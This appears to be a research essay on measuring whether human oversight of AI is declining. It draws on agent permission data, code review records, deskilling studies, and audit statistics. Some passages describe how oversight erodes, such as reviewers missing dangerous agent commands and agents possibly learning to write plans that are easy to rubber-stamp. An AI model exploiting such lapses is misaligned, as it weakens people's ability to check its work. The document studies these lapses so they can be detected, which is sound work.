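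Researchers need a good prediction of the pattern, and they should settle on it before examining the data. A poor prediction usually delays detection, because less of the real change matches it. If researchers choose the pattern after seeing the data, they can always find one that appears to be growing, and choosing the year of a break afterwards creates the same problem. Guan and colleagues' imaginary observers had an unusually good prediction, taken from simulations that ran until 2014. But the earliest date, 1957, did not depend on that prediction, because a simple comparison of trend and noise at each place gave the same year.

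A prediction must also specify where each part of the pattern should appear. In July 2025 a report for the US Department of Energy argued that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000, contrary to the human fingerprint. Santer replied that only the lower stratosphere, at about 15 to 20 km, had warmed. Satellite data for the layers between 25 and 50 km showed no warming.

For human oversight, the order in which offices adopt AI might provide a useful pattern. Suppose half of a government's benefits offices introduce an AI drafting tool this year and the other half two years later. If the tool reduces full reviews, the rate of full reviews should fall first in the early group and then in the late one. A national hiring freeze would probably lower the rate in both groups at about the same time. Comparing the groups would therefore remove much of the shared noise and help to separate AI from other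 causes, but only until the late group adopts the tool. After that, the comparison could not reveal a steady decline of the same speed in both groups, because the difference between them would stay constant.

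## Finding records of how much people still check AI systems

The benefits office in the earlier examples had one figure a year, always defined in the same way, going back to before it used AI. No published record of human oversight has all of these features, but some come close enough to be useful. The best of them count how often people review code before it goes into use.

### Measures for a whole society

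For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content people still create and how common close relationships with AI become. Their political indicators include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

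Most of these are proposals for new records. One older measure they mention, labour's share of national income, has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Because it has varied so little, even a small change would be detectable. But it would probably be a late sign of lost oversight, because a firm can stop checking its AI systems long before it cuts its wage bill. Trade and weaker unions can also lower labour's share.

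### Conversations in which people defer to AI

*Who's in Charge?* looks for a loss of influence in individual conversations. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI models from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A second rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, that the user would leave moral judgements to the AI, and that the user would hand over personal decisions or actions. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

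The most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers instead studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

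The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened gradually over several months. People also began to discuss more personal topics, although the rates rose within those topics too. The mix of ratings may also have changed. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models halve the complaints, the worrying share rises from 3% to 3.75%, even though nobody defers to AI more than before.

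The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but a one-level error can move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate" and so into the count. A constant error would have little effect on the trend. The study's larger limitation is that it measures deference in people's personal lives, which may change quite differently from how carefully they check an AI system's work.

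### Tasks that people hand over whole

Anthropic also publishes a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The reports divide conversations into "augmentation", in which a person and the AI work together, and "automation", in which the AI does most of the work. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a complete task.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the directive share had risen from 27% to 39%. Later readings showed less movement towards handing over control. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that augmentation fell from 57% to 52% in the year to January 2026. In its next report, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly by February, while automation had fallen sharply among developers who connect their own software to Claude.

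Each of these readings came from a sample of about a week, so the time of year could affect it. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on a break. New users also brought more casual questions. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced the weekly samples with continuous sampling, which should reduce this noise but may also have shifted the measured levels.

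A more serious problem is that delegated work can disappear from chat records. Programmers have been moving from ordinary chats to Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs code. In the June report, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. If people move their most hands-off work to Claude Code, the remaining chats will look more collaborative even as people delegate more overall.

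### Letting coding agents act without approval

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, so its logs contain a nearly direct count of human checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study, published in February 2026, in which new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions and more experienced users did so more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study, describes trust building gradually, but cautions that some users may just be changing default settings they never wanted.

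In chats, by contrast, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks. Neither comparison shows a trend, because both compare different people in the same period. If enough cautious newcomers joined Claude Code, the overall share of unapproved sessions could fall even if every existing user was checking less.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about 1 percentage point a week. Most of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission requests.

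A trend that steep should be easy to detect, but it exaggerates how quickly behaviour is changing. A rule stays in force until someone removes it, so each user needs to create it only once. If a constant fraction of the users without a rule got tired of the prompts each month and created one, the total number of users with a rule would keep rising even though people's patience had not changed.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, software checks the agent's actions and usually decides whether to allow them, so the user sees far fewer requests. Any count of human approvals will therefore shift to a lower level at that date.

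Mitchell and colleagues gather other evidence that people who supervise AI agents check less carefully than the approvals suggest. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Some felt so distant from the code that they struggled to fix even simple problems. Most of this evidence comes from single studies and personal accounts, so it helps explain how oversight could weaken, but not how fast. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents to write plans that are easy to skim and accept.

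### Human review of code

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can examine before it is added to the main code. The system records who reviewed each change and what they wrote. Companies used this process long before AI agents, so its records are a better source for a trend than permission requests.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed changes per engineer within a year.

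The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages hide an increase in the total amount of human review. The company was handling 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If the starting percentages also apply to early 2025, then for every 100 changes the company handled then, it now handles about 310:

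| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by anyone but AI, if at all | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number they never looked at grew ninefold. Oversight rose if measured by effort but fell if measured by coverage. Coverage seems more relevant here, because an unreviewed change can cause harm no matter how hard reviewers worked on the others.

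Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for a similar change in public AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from late 2025 to mid-2026. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary contributors' changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

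Human review declined most clearly among 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but that share later fell below 30%. In projects that were active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%.

By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. If the number of comments had stayed the same, that growth in code would have reduced the rate to about 35% of its earlier level. Reviewers may therefore have been giving roughly as much attention as before, but spreading it over far more code.

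The two studies differ on whether people review a smaller share of changes, but both found that people comment less on what they review. Thoroughness is therefore a more promising signal than the review rate, but it is harder to measure because reviewers now use AI too. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that they then checked. A comment under a person's name in 2026 may reflect less human attention than one from 2021, or a better understanding of the code.

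AI companies have also begun to publish figures on their own work. Bodkin and colleagues report that in 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, Claude completed most of the task from a general request while a person supervised. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a measure of whether staff understand what the AI produced.

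### What could replace a control run

Climate scientists can estimate noise from simulations that leave out human influence. Researchers who study oversight need a period or a group without AI, but the available records are short and mostly begin after people started using AI.

| Record | Who holds the data | First reading | Readings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference in rated conversations | Anthropic | Late 2024 | Monthly for about a year |
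| Whole tasks handed over in chats | Anthropic | Around January 2025 | A few one-week samples, then continuous sampling |
| Standing permissions for coding agents | Anthropic | 2026 | One share, with a growth rate |
| Human review at one company | The company | January 2024 | Monthly to April 2026 |
| Human review in public AI projects | Public, on GitHub | Early 2024 | Four quarters, with a gap of a year and a half |

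Larger samples do not solve this problem. In another study of Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but the earliest took place in October 2025. A sample that large can describe very precisely how people behave with an agent without including any data on how they behaved before they had one.

The simplest substitute is data from before 2022, when few people used generative AI at work. Bodkin and colleagues' single quarter from 2024 gives a starting level, but one quarter isn't enough to show how much that level normally varies. Several years of earlier quarters would let researchers estimate the noise and the autocorrelation. They would also show whether comments were already becoming sparser for other reasons, such as larger projects or new review software. Earlier data can help only with checks that existed then, so permission records have no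 such baseline, because nobody approved a coding agent's commands in 2019.

Another option is to compare people who use AI with people who have not yet started. He and colleagues did this to estimate how much AI increased developers' output. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use had not changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. They could not simply compare users with non-users, because the earliest adopters had been far more productive even before they used AI. The estimated increase ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method and comparison group.

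The same comparison is less useful for oversight. The company introduced automated review for everyone at about the same time, so after June 2025 AI reviewed 82% of changes, whether or not their authors used AI that month. Subtracting the trend among non-users would therefore remove most of the effect of that decision. The number of non-users also fell to only 36 developers after a major model release in February 2026. The comparison did show that after individual developers started using AI, they reviewed more changes, but their approvals without comment grew faster than their reviews with comments.

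Comparing firms that adopt AI at different times, like the early and late groups of benefits offices, could capture company-wide decisions. But firms that wait may have older code or stricter regulators, and their employees may use AI without telling anyone. Improvements in AI models also reach many firms at once. Anthropic's switch to auto mode is a small example of staggered adoption, because enterprise customers were due to switch later than individuals and teams. That delay could help show how a default setting affects human approvals, but it is too short to show the effects of years of reliance on AI.

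Public code review records, extended to cover years before 2022, seem the best available place to start. They could show whether human review has moved outside its normal range. To work out how much of any change AI caused, researchers would also need to compare firms that adopted AI at different times but count reviews in the same way.

### Justified trust or lost oversight

Even a well-established decline in checking may not be harmful. People check a new colleague's work closely at first and less often as the colleague proves reliable, and they may be doing the same with AI. The Anthropic study of coding agents found that users gave them less independence than the agents seemed able to handle, so some of the decline in approvals could be a sensible correction.

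The approval rate alone cannot establish whether users still check what Claude does. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which would be reasonable if 97% of the requests were safe. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so some users may have stopped paying attention to individual commands while still scrutinising the decisions that matter more.

A better test is to count the errors people miss per check. Suppose the benefits office hires experts to re-examine a random sample of the AI-drafted decisions that caseworkers have reviewed. In each case below, caseworkers randomly choose which decisions to review.

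| | Before | Better AI | Weaker review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts with an error | 10% | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| Drafts that caseworkers review | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors they catch when they review | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors missed per 100 reviews | 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Errors that get through per 1,000 drafts | 52 | 30 | 88 | 26 |

The share of drafts reviewed halves in all three later cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Errors missed per 100 reviews fall to 0.8 if the AI has improved and rise to 6 if caseworkers have become careless. When both happen, the figure barely changes, even though caseworkers catch only half the share of errors they used to. Fewer errors get through, so the public is better off for now, but the office depends on the AI staying accurate, and its caseworkers would be a poor safeguard if a later version were worse.

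The office can separate these effects by planting errors itself. It knows how many it planted, so it can calculate the share that caseworkers miss, regardless of how accurate the AI is. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries" and suggest that managers respond to misses with a break, a change of task or more training.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the results, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real", but noted that automated checks also miss some dangerous actions.

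The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it was about to replace much of it. Even so, the drop within sessions is hard to explain as justified trust, since the planted commands were just as dangerous at the end as at the beginning. To measure a trend over years, someone would need to repeat the test with similar testers and equally obvious dangers. With about 1,000 testers each time, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to three percentage points between two rounds.

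Without planted errors, researchers have to rely on mistakes that people find later. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly while human review declined. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The fall could mean that the code had improved, that automated reviewers were catching the errors, or that nobody had found the errors yet. The measure also misses security flaws and other problems that nobody fixes by reversing a change.

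Any of these measures would need to be broken down by kind of task. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take a person longer. People who trust Claude because it did well on short tasks may therefore be wrong to trust it on long ones, and an average dominated by short tasks would hide the difference.

Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use data on review times and missed errors to judge individual workers, and that reviewers may start working to improve their scores. A reviewer who knows there is a minimum review time can leave the page open while doing something else. Catching planted errors without reading the work is harder, provided the errors resemble the AI's real mistakes and reviewers cannot learn to recognise them.

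## Testing what people can still do without AI

A caseworker who approves a correct AI draft leaves the same record whether or not she could have decided the claim herself. A planted error reveals more, but if she misses it, she may have been careless or she may not know the rule. To find out whether caseworkers could still do the work, the office has to score what they do without the AI.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that AI companies' usage records cover what people do with AI and what they produce, but not whether they are becoming more capable of doing it alone. Output and unaided ability can move in opposite directions. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students did a coding task with ChatGPT and 26 did it without. The ChatGPT group averaged 89% on the task, compared with 69% for the other group, but on a test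 two days later of what they remembered about the code, the ChatGPT group averaged 39% and the other group 52%.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts can get worse comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They switched it on or off at random by date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

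Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused the drop in detection rates. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise to Poland's suspension of its screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that people with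 an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Detection rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had initially been highest, as would be expected if those initial rates had been high partly by luck.

In a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors were moving their attention to other parts of the examination. They called this "skill reallocation" and thought it dangerous only where hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study only to generate hypotheses.

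The 95% range covers only chance differences in which patients came in. The study has one period before AI was introduced and one after, so it can't show how much the rate normally varies from quarter to quarter. If that variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference would rise from 2.3 points to 3.6, and the fall would no longer be statistically significant. Two periods also can't establish a trend. A steady loss of 6 points every three months is implausible, because the doctors would have stopped finding adenomas within a year.

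Later studies have found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Calculated from the counts, the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a loss of 4 points is still possible. The seven less experienced doctors also showed no significant change after adjustment, but their first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

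Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is removed entirely, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the Polish figure is more relevant to an office that uses AI every day and has to work without it one morning.

The closest to a continuous record comes from a single Japanese hospital, where half of the examination rooms had AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked detection there for three years, using 4,712 matched colonoscopies, and found no decline in the rooms without AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, was positive about the result but noted that some of the AI system's developers had worked on the study and that it had left out beginners. In both the Polish and the Japanese clinics, about half of the examinations were still unaided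 after AI was introduced, so neither study can show what happens when unaided practice stops completely.

### Trials that take the AI away

Randomised trials can rule out causes such as a heavier workload. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 adults a series of fraction problems. Some had a chatbot for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems, while people who had never had the chatbot solved 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

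But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants reach that threshold. They therefore repeated the experiment with 667 people, using an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.36. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers scored 65%, and those who had asked for hints scored 76%, but participants had chosen how to use it.

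The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget fractions. The chatbot users had less practice, and some may have lost patience. In the first experiment, the chatbot users skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group, but the difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment.

The direction of the effect varies across other trials. Fan describes one with about 1,000 school students, in which an ordinary chatbot lowered later unaided maths scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss. In another, with 211 students, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites a decision-making experiment that found neither a loss nor a gain after the AI was removed. Trattner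 argues that to show the AI made no practical difference, researchers should state beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

Most of these trials tested people who were still learning, so the results are better evidence about future recruits than about experienced staff. Each trial measured a single difference, minutes to weeks after people had used the AI.

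Two larger studies each cover more than two years. Trattner summarises one that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell, but the estimate depends on how comparable the students who adopted it at different times were. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice habits suggested heavier reliance on AI improved more slowly, except those who also appeared on elite contest rosters. Codeforces does not enforce any limit on AI, so its ratings do not reliably measure unaided skill. The researchers also used results from contests that prohibit AI, but only strong programmers reach those.

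### Pilots without their automation

Airlines have faced this problem for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained until they were proficient, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

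Casner and colleagues found a similar split among 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the automation off, the pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the route without a significant error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off.

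Overseeing an AI system is more like diagnosing a faulty altimeter than steering a plane. Giving caseworkers full marks for noticing that a draft looks odd would overstate their ability, so a test should also score whether they can find and correct the error.

Later work found that handling skills can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. Earlier, in *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reported that 30 airline pilots flying basic manoeuvres without automation performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot.

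Despite decades of concern, these three studies of working pilots tested each pilot only once. They found that many pilots had weak unaided skills and that those with less recent practice did worse, but they could not measure how fast any pilot's skills declined.

Pilots may lack practice partly because their flying is monitored. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying manually because they do not want to trigger alerts in the systems that record flight data.

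### How much the scores vary

To calculate a detection time, the office would need to know how much scores vary when nothing is changing. Few studies report this. However, the Norwegian study lists each doctor's results in every phase, and Liu and colleagues give the spread of individual changes between their pretest and final test. The first row below is calculated from the Norwegian counts. All figures are standard deviations, in percentage points.

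| Test without AI | Spread between people | Spread of individual changes between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian doctors' polyp detection | 10 | 7 |
| Three fraction problems, group that never had AI | 32 | 35 |
| Students' memory of code they wrote without AI | 15 to 16 | Not reported |

The 7-point spread for the doctors comes from the ten who did at least 40 colonoscopies in both the first and last phases. Dividing it by √2 gives about 5 points of noise for one doctor in one phase. Chance differences in which patients came in would alone produce a spread of about 6 points, so most of this noise would shrink if each doctor examined more patients. A test with only three fraction problems is far noisier, because one mistake lowers the score by 33 points.

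Testing the same people each time also helps. If researchers test the same ten doctors twice, the average change has a standard error of about 2.2 points. With ten different doctors the second time, it would be about 4.3 points, because the differences between people would no longer cancel out.

None of these figures includes anything that raises or lowers everyone's score on the same date, such as an unusually hard set of questions. Suppose 50 caseworkers each have 5 points of individual noise, which falls to 0.7 points in the group's average, and the difficulty of the test varies by 2 points from year to year. The yearly average then has 2.1 points of noise, and testing 500 caseworkers would reduce it only to 2.0. Researchers need several test dates to estimate this shared noise, and most of the trials have one or two.

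### A test that an office could repeat

The benefits office could build a usable record as follows, ideally starting a few years before it introduces AI:

1. It collects old claims on which several experts agree, and divides them into ten sets of similar difficulty. Some claims come with a draft decision that contains a planted error.
2. Each year, the same 50 caseworkers decide one set each without AI, with the same time limit and the same access to the rulebook. All ten sets are in use every year, and no caseworker sees the same set twice.
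3. New caseworkers take the test on the day they join and again a year later. The office reports their results separately.
4. Examiners mark every answer against a fixed key. Each year they also re-mark some old answers without knowing the original marks, to check that they have not become stricter or more lenient.

Rotating the sets, as Trattner also recommends, prevents one hard set from lowering a whole year's average. If a new law changes the correct answer for some claims, the office can drop those claims and recalculate the earlier years without them.

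Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They also want hospitals to schedule regular work with the AI off, to maintain unaided skills. An office that scheduled such work should record when it started, because the extra practice could change the trend the test is meant to measure.

### Practice effects and staff turnover

People get better at a test by taking it, even if they never see the same question twice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles without asking for AI help improved substantially between the first and last parts of a single experiment.

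In the benefits office, this could hide a real decline. Suppose caseworkers' true ability starts at 80 points and falls by 2 points a year, while familiarity with the test adds 3 points to their scores at the second test, 5 at the third and 6 from the fourth onwards. Their average scores would be 80, 81, 81, 80 and 78. The fourth average would be the same as the first, although their true ability had fallen by 6 points.

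The office can measure the practice effect by each year testing a few randomly chosen caseworkers who have similar experience but have never taken the test. If they average 74 while the regular panel averages 80, familiarity with the test probably accounts for the difference. Trattner proposes a similar check for experiments, in which only a random part of each group takes an intermediate test.

Staff turnover can create a decline that a fixed panel would miss. Suppose every experienced caseworker scores 80, every newcomer who trained with AI scores 60, and nobody's score changes. If the office replaces a tenth of its original staff each year, its average falls by 2 points a year while the panel stays at 80. More practice for the experienced staff would not help, because the decline comes from replacing them with lower-scoring newcomers.

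A panel can also seem to improve because its weaker members leave. Something similar happened in the Norwegian study, where the less experienced doctors' combined rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% afterward. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started below the group's average. Among the other four, the rate rose only from 37.5% to 38.8%. The office can avoid this mistake by comparing each person with their own earlier score and reporting how many people left and how they had been scoring.

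The newcomers take the test on the day they join because their results could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as lower pay attracting weaker applicants. If each intake starts at the same level but improves less in its first year than earlier intakes did, the cause is more likely to be a change in what people learn on the job than a change in hiring.

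## Working out detection dates for a decline in oversight

To calculate how long a decline in human oversight would take to detect, researchers need the size of the yearly decline, the noise in the record, the autocorrelation and the number of readings a year. No published record yet provides all four, but an example with assumed values can still show which inputs matter most and how much a late start or a change of definition would delay detection.

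### A monthly audit of human checks

Suppose a government uses AI systems to draft consequential decisions, such as whether to grant someone a disability benefit or a visa. Each month, auditors pick 150 of these decisions at random and find out how many received a substantive human check, meaning that an official examined the evidence before accepting the AI's draft. At the start, 60% received one.

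Even if officials never changed their habits, the audited share would vary from month to month because each sample contains different decisions. With 150 decisions, this variation has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150), or 4 percentage points. The illustration treats it as the only noise, so one month's reading gives no clue to the next and φ is 0. It also assumes that:

- the share falls in a straight line, and AI is the only cause
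- the fall has begun by the time of the first audit
- the auditors never change their definition of a substantive check
- z is 3.3, which gives a 90% chance of detecting the fall.

If the share falls by 1 point a year, the detection time is (3.3 × 4 ÷ 1)^(2/3), or 5.6 years, and by then the share has fallen by 5.6 points. If it falls by 4 points a year, detection takes only 2.2 years, but by then the share has fallen by 8.9 points.

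Real audits would also pick up disturbances that last for months, such as a hiring freeze. If these raised φ to 0.5 without changing the total noise, the slower fall would take about 8 years to detect. A government that audited 150 decisions once a year, instead of every month, would need 12.8 years. The yearly audit takes longer because it covers a twelfth as many decisions. If auditors examined 1,800 decisions once a year, the noise would drop to 1.2 points and detection would again take 5.6 years.

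The table shows the detection dates these waits give for audits that begin in January 2026 or January 2028. The values for φ = 0.5 come from Weatherhead and colleagues, who used the exact expression for the error.

| Audit | Fall per year | Years to detect | Points lost during the audit | Begun in 2026 | Begun in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, φ = 0 | 1 point | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2031 | 2033 |
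| Monthly, φ = 0 | 4 points | 2.2 | 8.9 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Monthly, φ = 0.5 | 1 point | 7.9 | 7.9 | 2033 | 2035 |
| Monthly, φ = 0.5 | 4 points | 3.0 | 12 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Yearly, same noise | 1 point | 12.8 | 12.8 | 2038 | 2040 |
| Yearly, same noise | 4 points | 5.1 | 20 | 2031 | 2033 |

The test might detect a fall before these dates. In the first row, it has an even chance of detecting the fall by the start of 2030 and a 90% chance by the middle of 2031. The dates that allow for autocorrelation are much less certain, because the auditors would have to estimate φ. If they estimated it at 0.5 from their first two years of data, the 95% range for the 7.9-year wait would be 4.9 to 12.7 years. An audit begun in 2026 might then detect the slower fall between late 2030 and 2038.

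Starting the audit two years late can delay detection by two years and also hide the early part of the decline. If the share began falling by 4 points a year in January 2026 and the audit began in January 2028, the total loss at detection would be 16.9 points instead of 8.9. The auditors would not know about the first 8 points, because their record would begin at 52%, and they might take that as the normal level.

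Larger samples help as long as chance is the main source of noise. With 600 decisions a month, the noise halves to 2 points and the slower fall becomes detectable after 3.5 years. But if officials' real behaviour also varies by 3 points from month to month, the total noise is 5 points with 150 decisions and still 3.2 points with 2,400. Increasing the sample sixteenfold then shortens the wait only from 6.5 years to 4.8.

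### When the definition keeps changing

The definition used in an audit will probably change if the audit runs for years. Rules written for an official who reads a drafted letter do not fit an AI agent that handles a whole claim, and each revision of the rules may change the measured share by an unknown amount.

The formula for a single level shift does not cover this case, but the same reasoning does. If the definition changes every L years and the auditors don't know the size of each step, they can compare readings only within each stretch of L years. The slope from one stretch has a standard error of σ√(12/m) ÷ L^(3/2). A record of n years contains n/L stretches, and averaging their slopes divides the error by √(n/L), which leaves

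standard error = σ√(12/m) ÷ (L√n)

Setting ω, the yearly fall, equal to z standard errors and solving for n gives

n = [zσ√(12/m) ÷ (ωL)]²

This applies when the readings are independent and the record spans several redefinitions. With a new definition every two years, the fall of 1 point a year takes (13.2 ÷ 2)², or about 44 years, to detect. With a new definition every year, it takes 174 years, but the share would reach zero after 60 years.

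The wait grows so much because an unbroken record gains most of its precision from comparing readings that are far apart. Readings from before and after a redefinition can't be compared, so extra years only add more short stretches to the average. Even for a fast decline of 4 points a year, annual redefinitions lengthen the wait from 2.2 years to 10.9, by which time the share has fallen from 60% to about 16%.

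Published measures of AI use already change this often. The March 2025 release of Anthropic's Economic Index covered only consumer apps. Releases since September 2025 have also covered businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude, and Anthropic changed its sampling method in June 2026.

To fix this, the auditors should classify the same decisions under both the old and new definitions, as meteorologists do when they run old and new instruments side by side. If they compared the three months before the change with the three months after it, their estimate of the step would have an error of 3.3 points, because the two periods contain different decisions. Classifying the same decisions twice removes most of that error.

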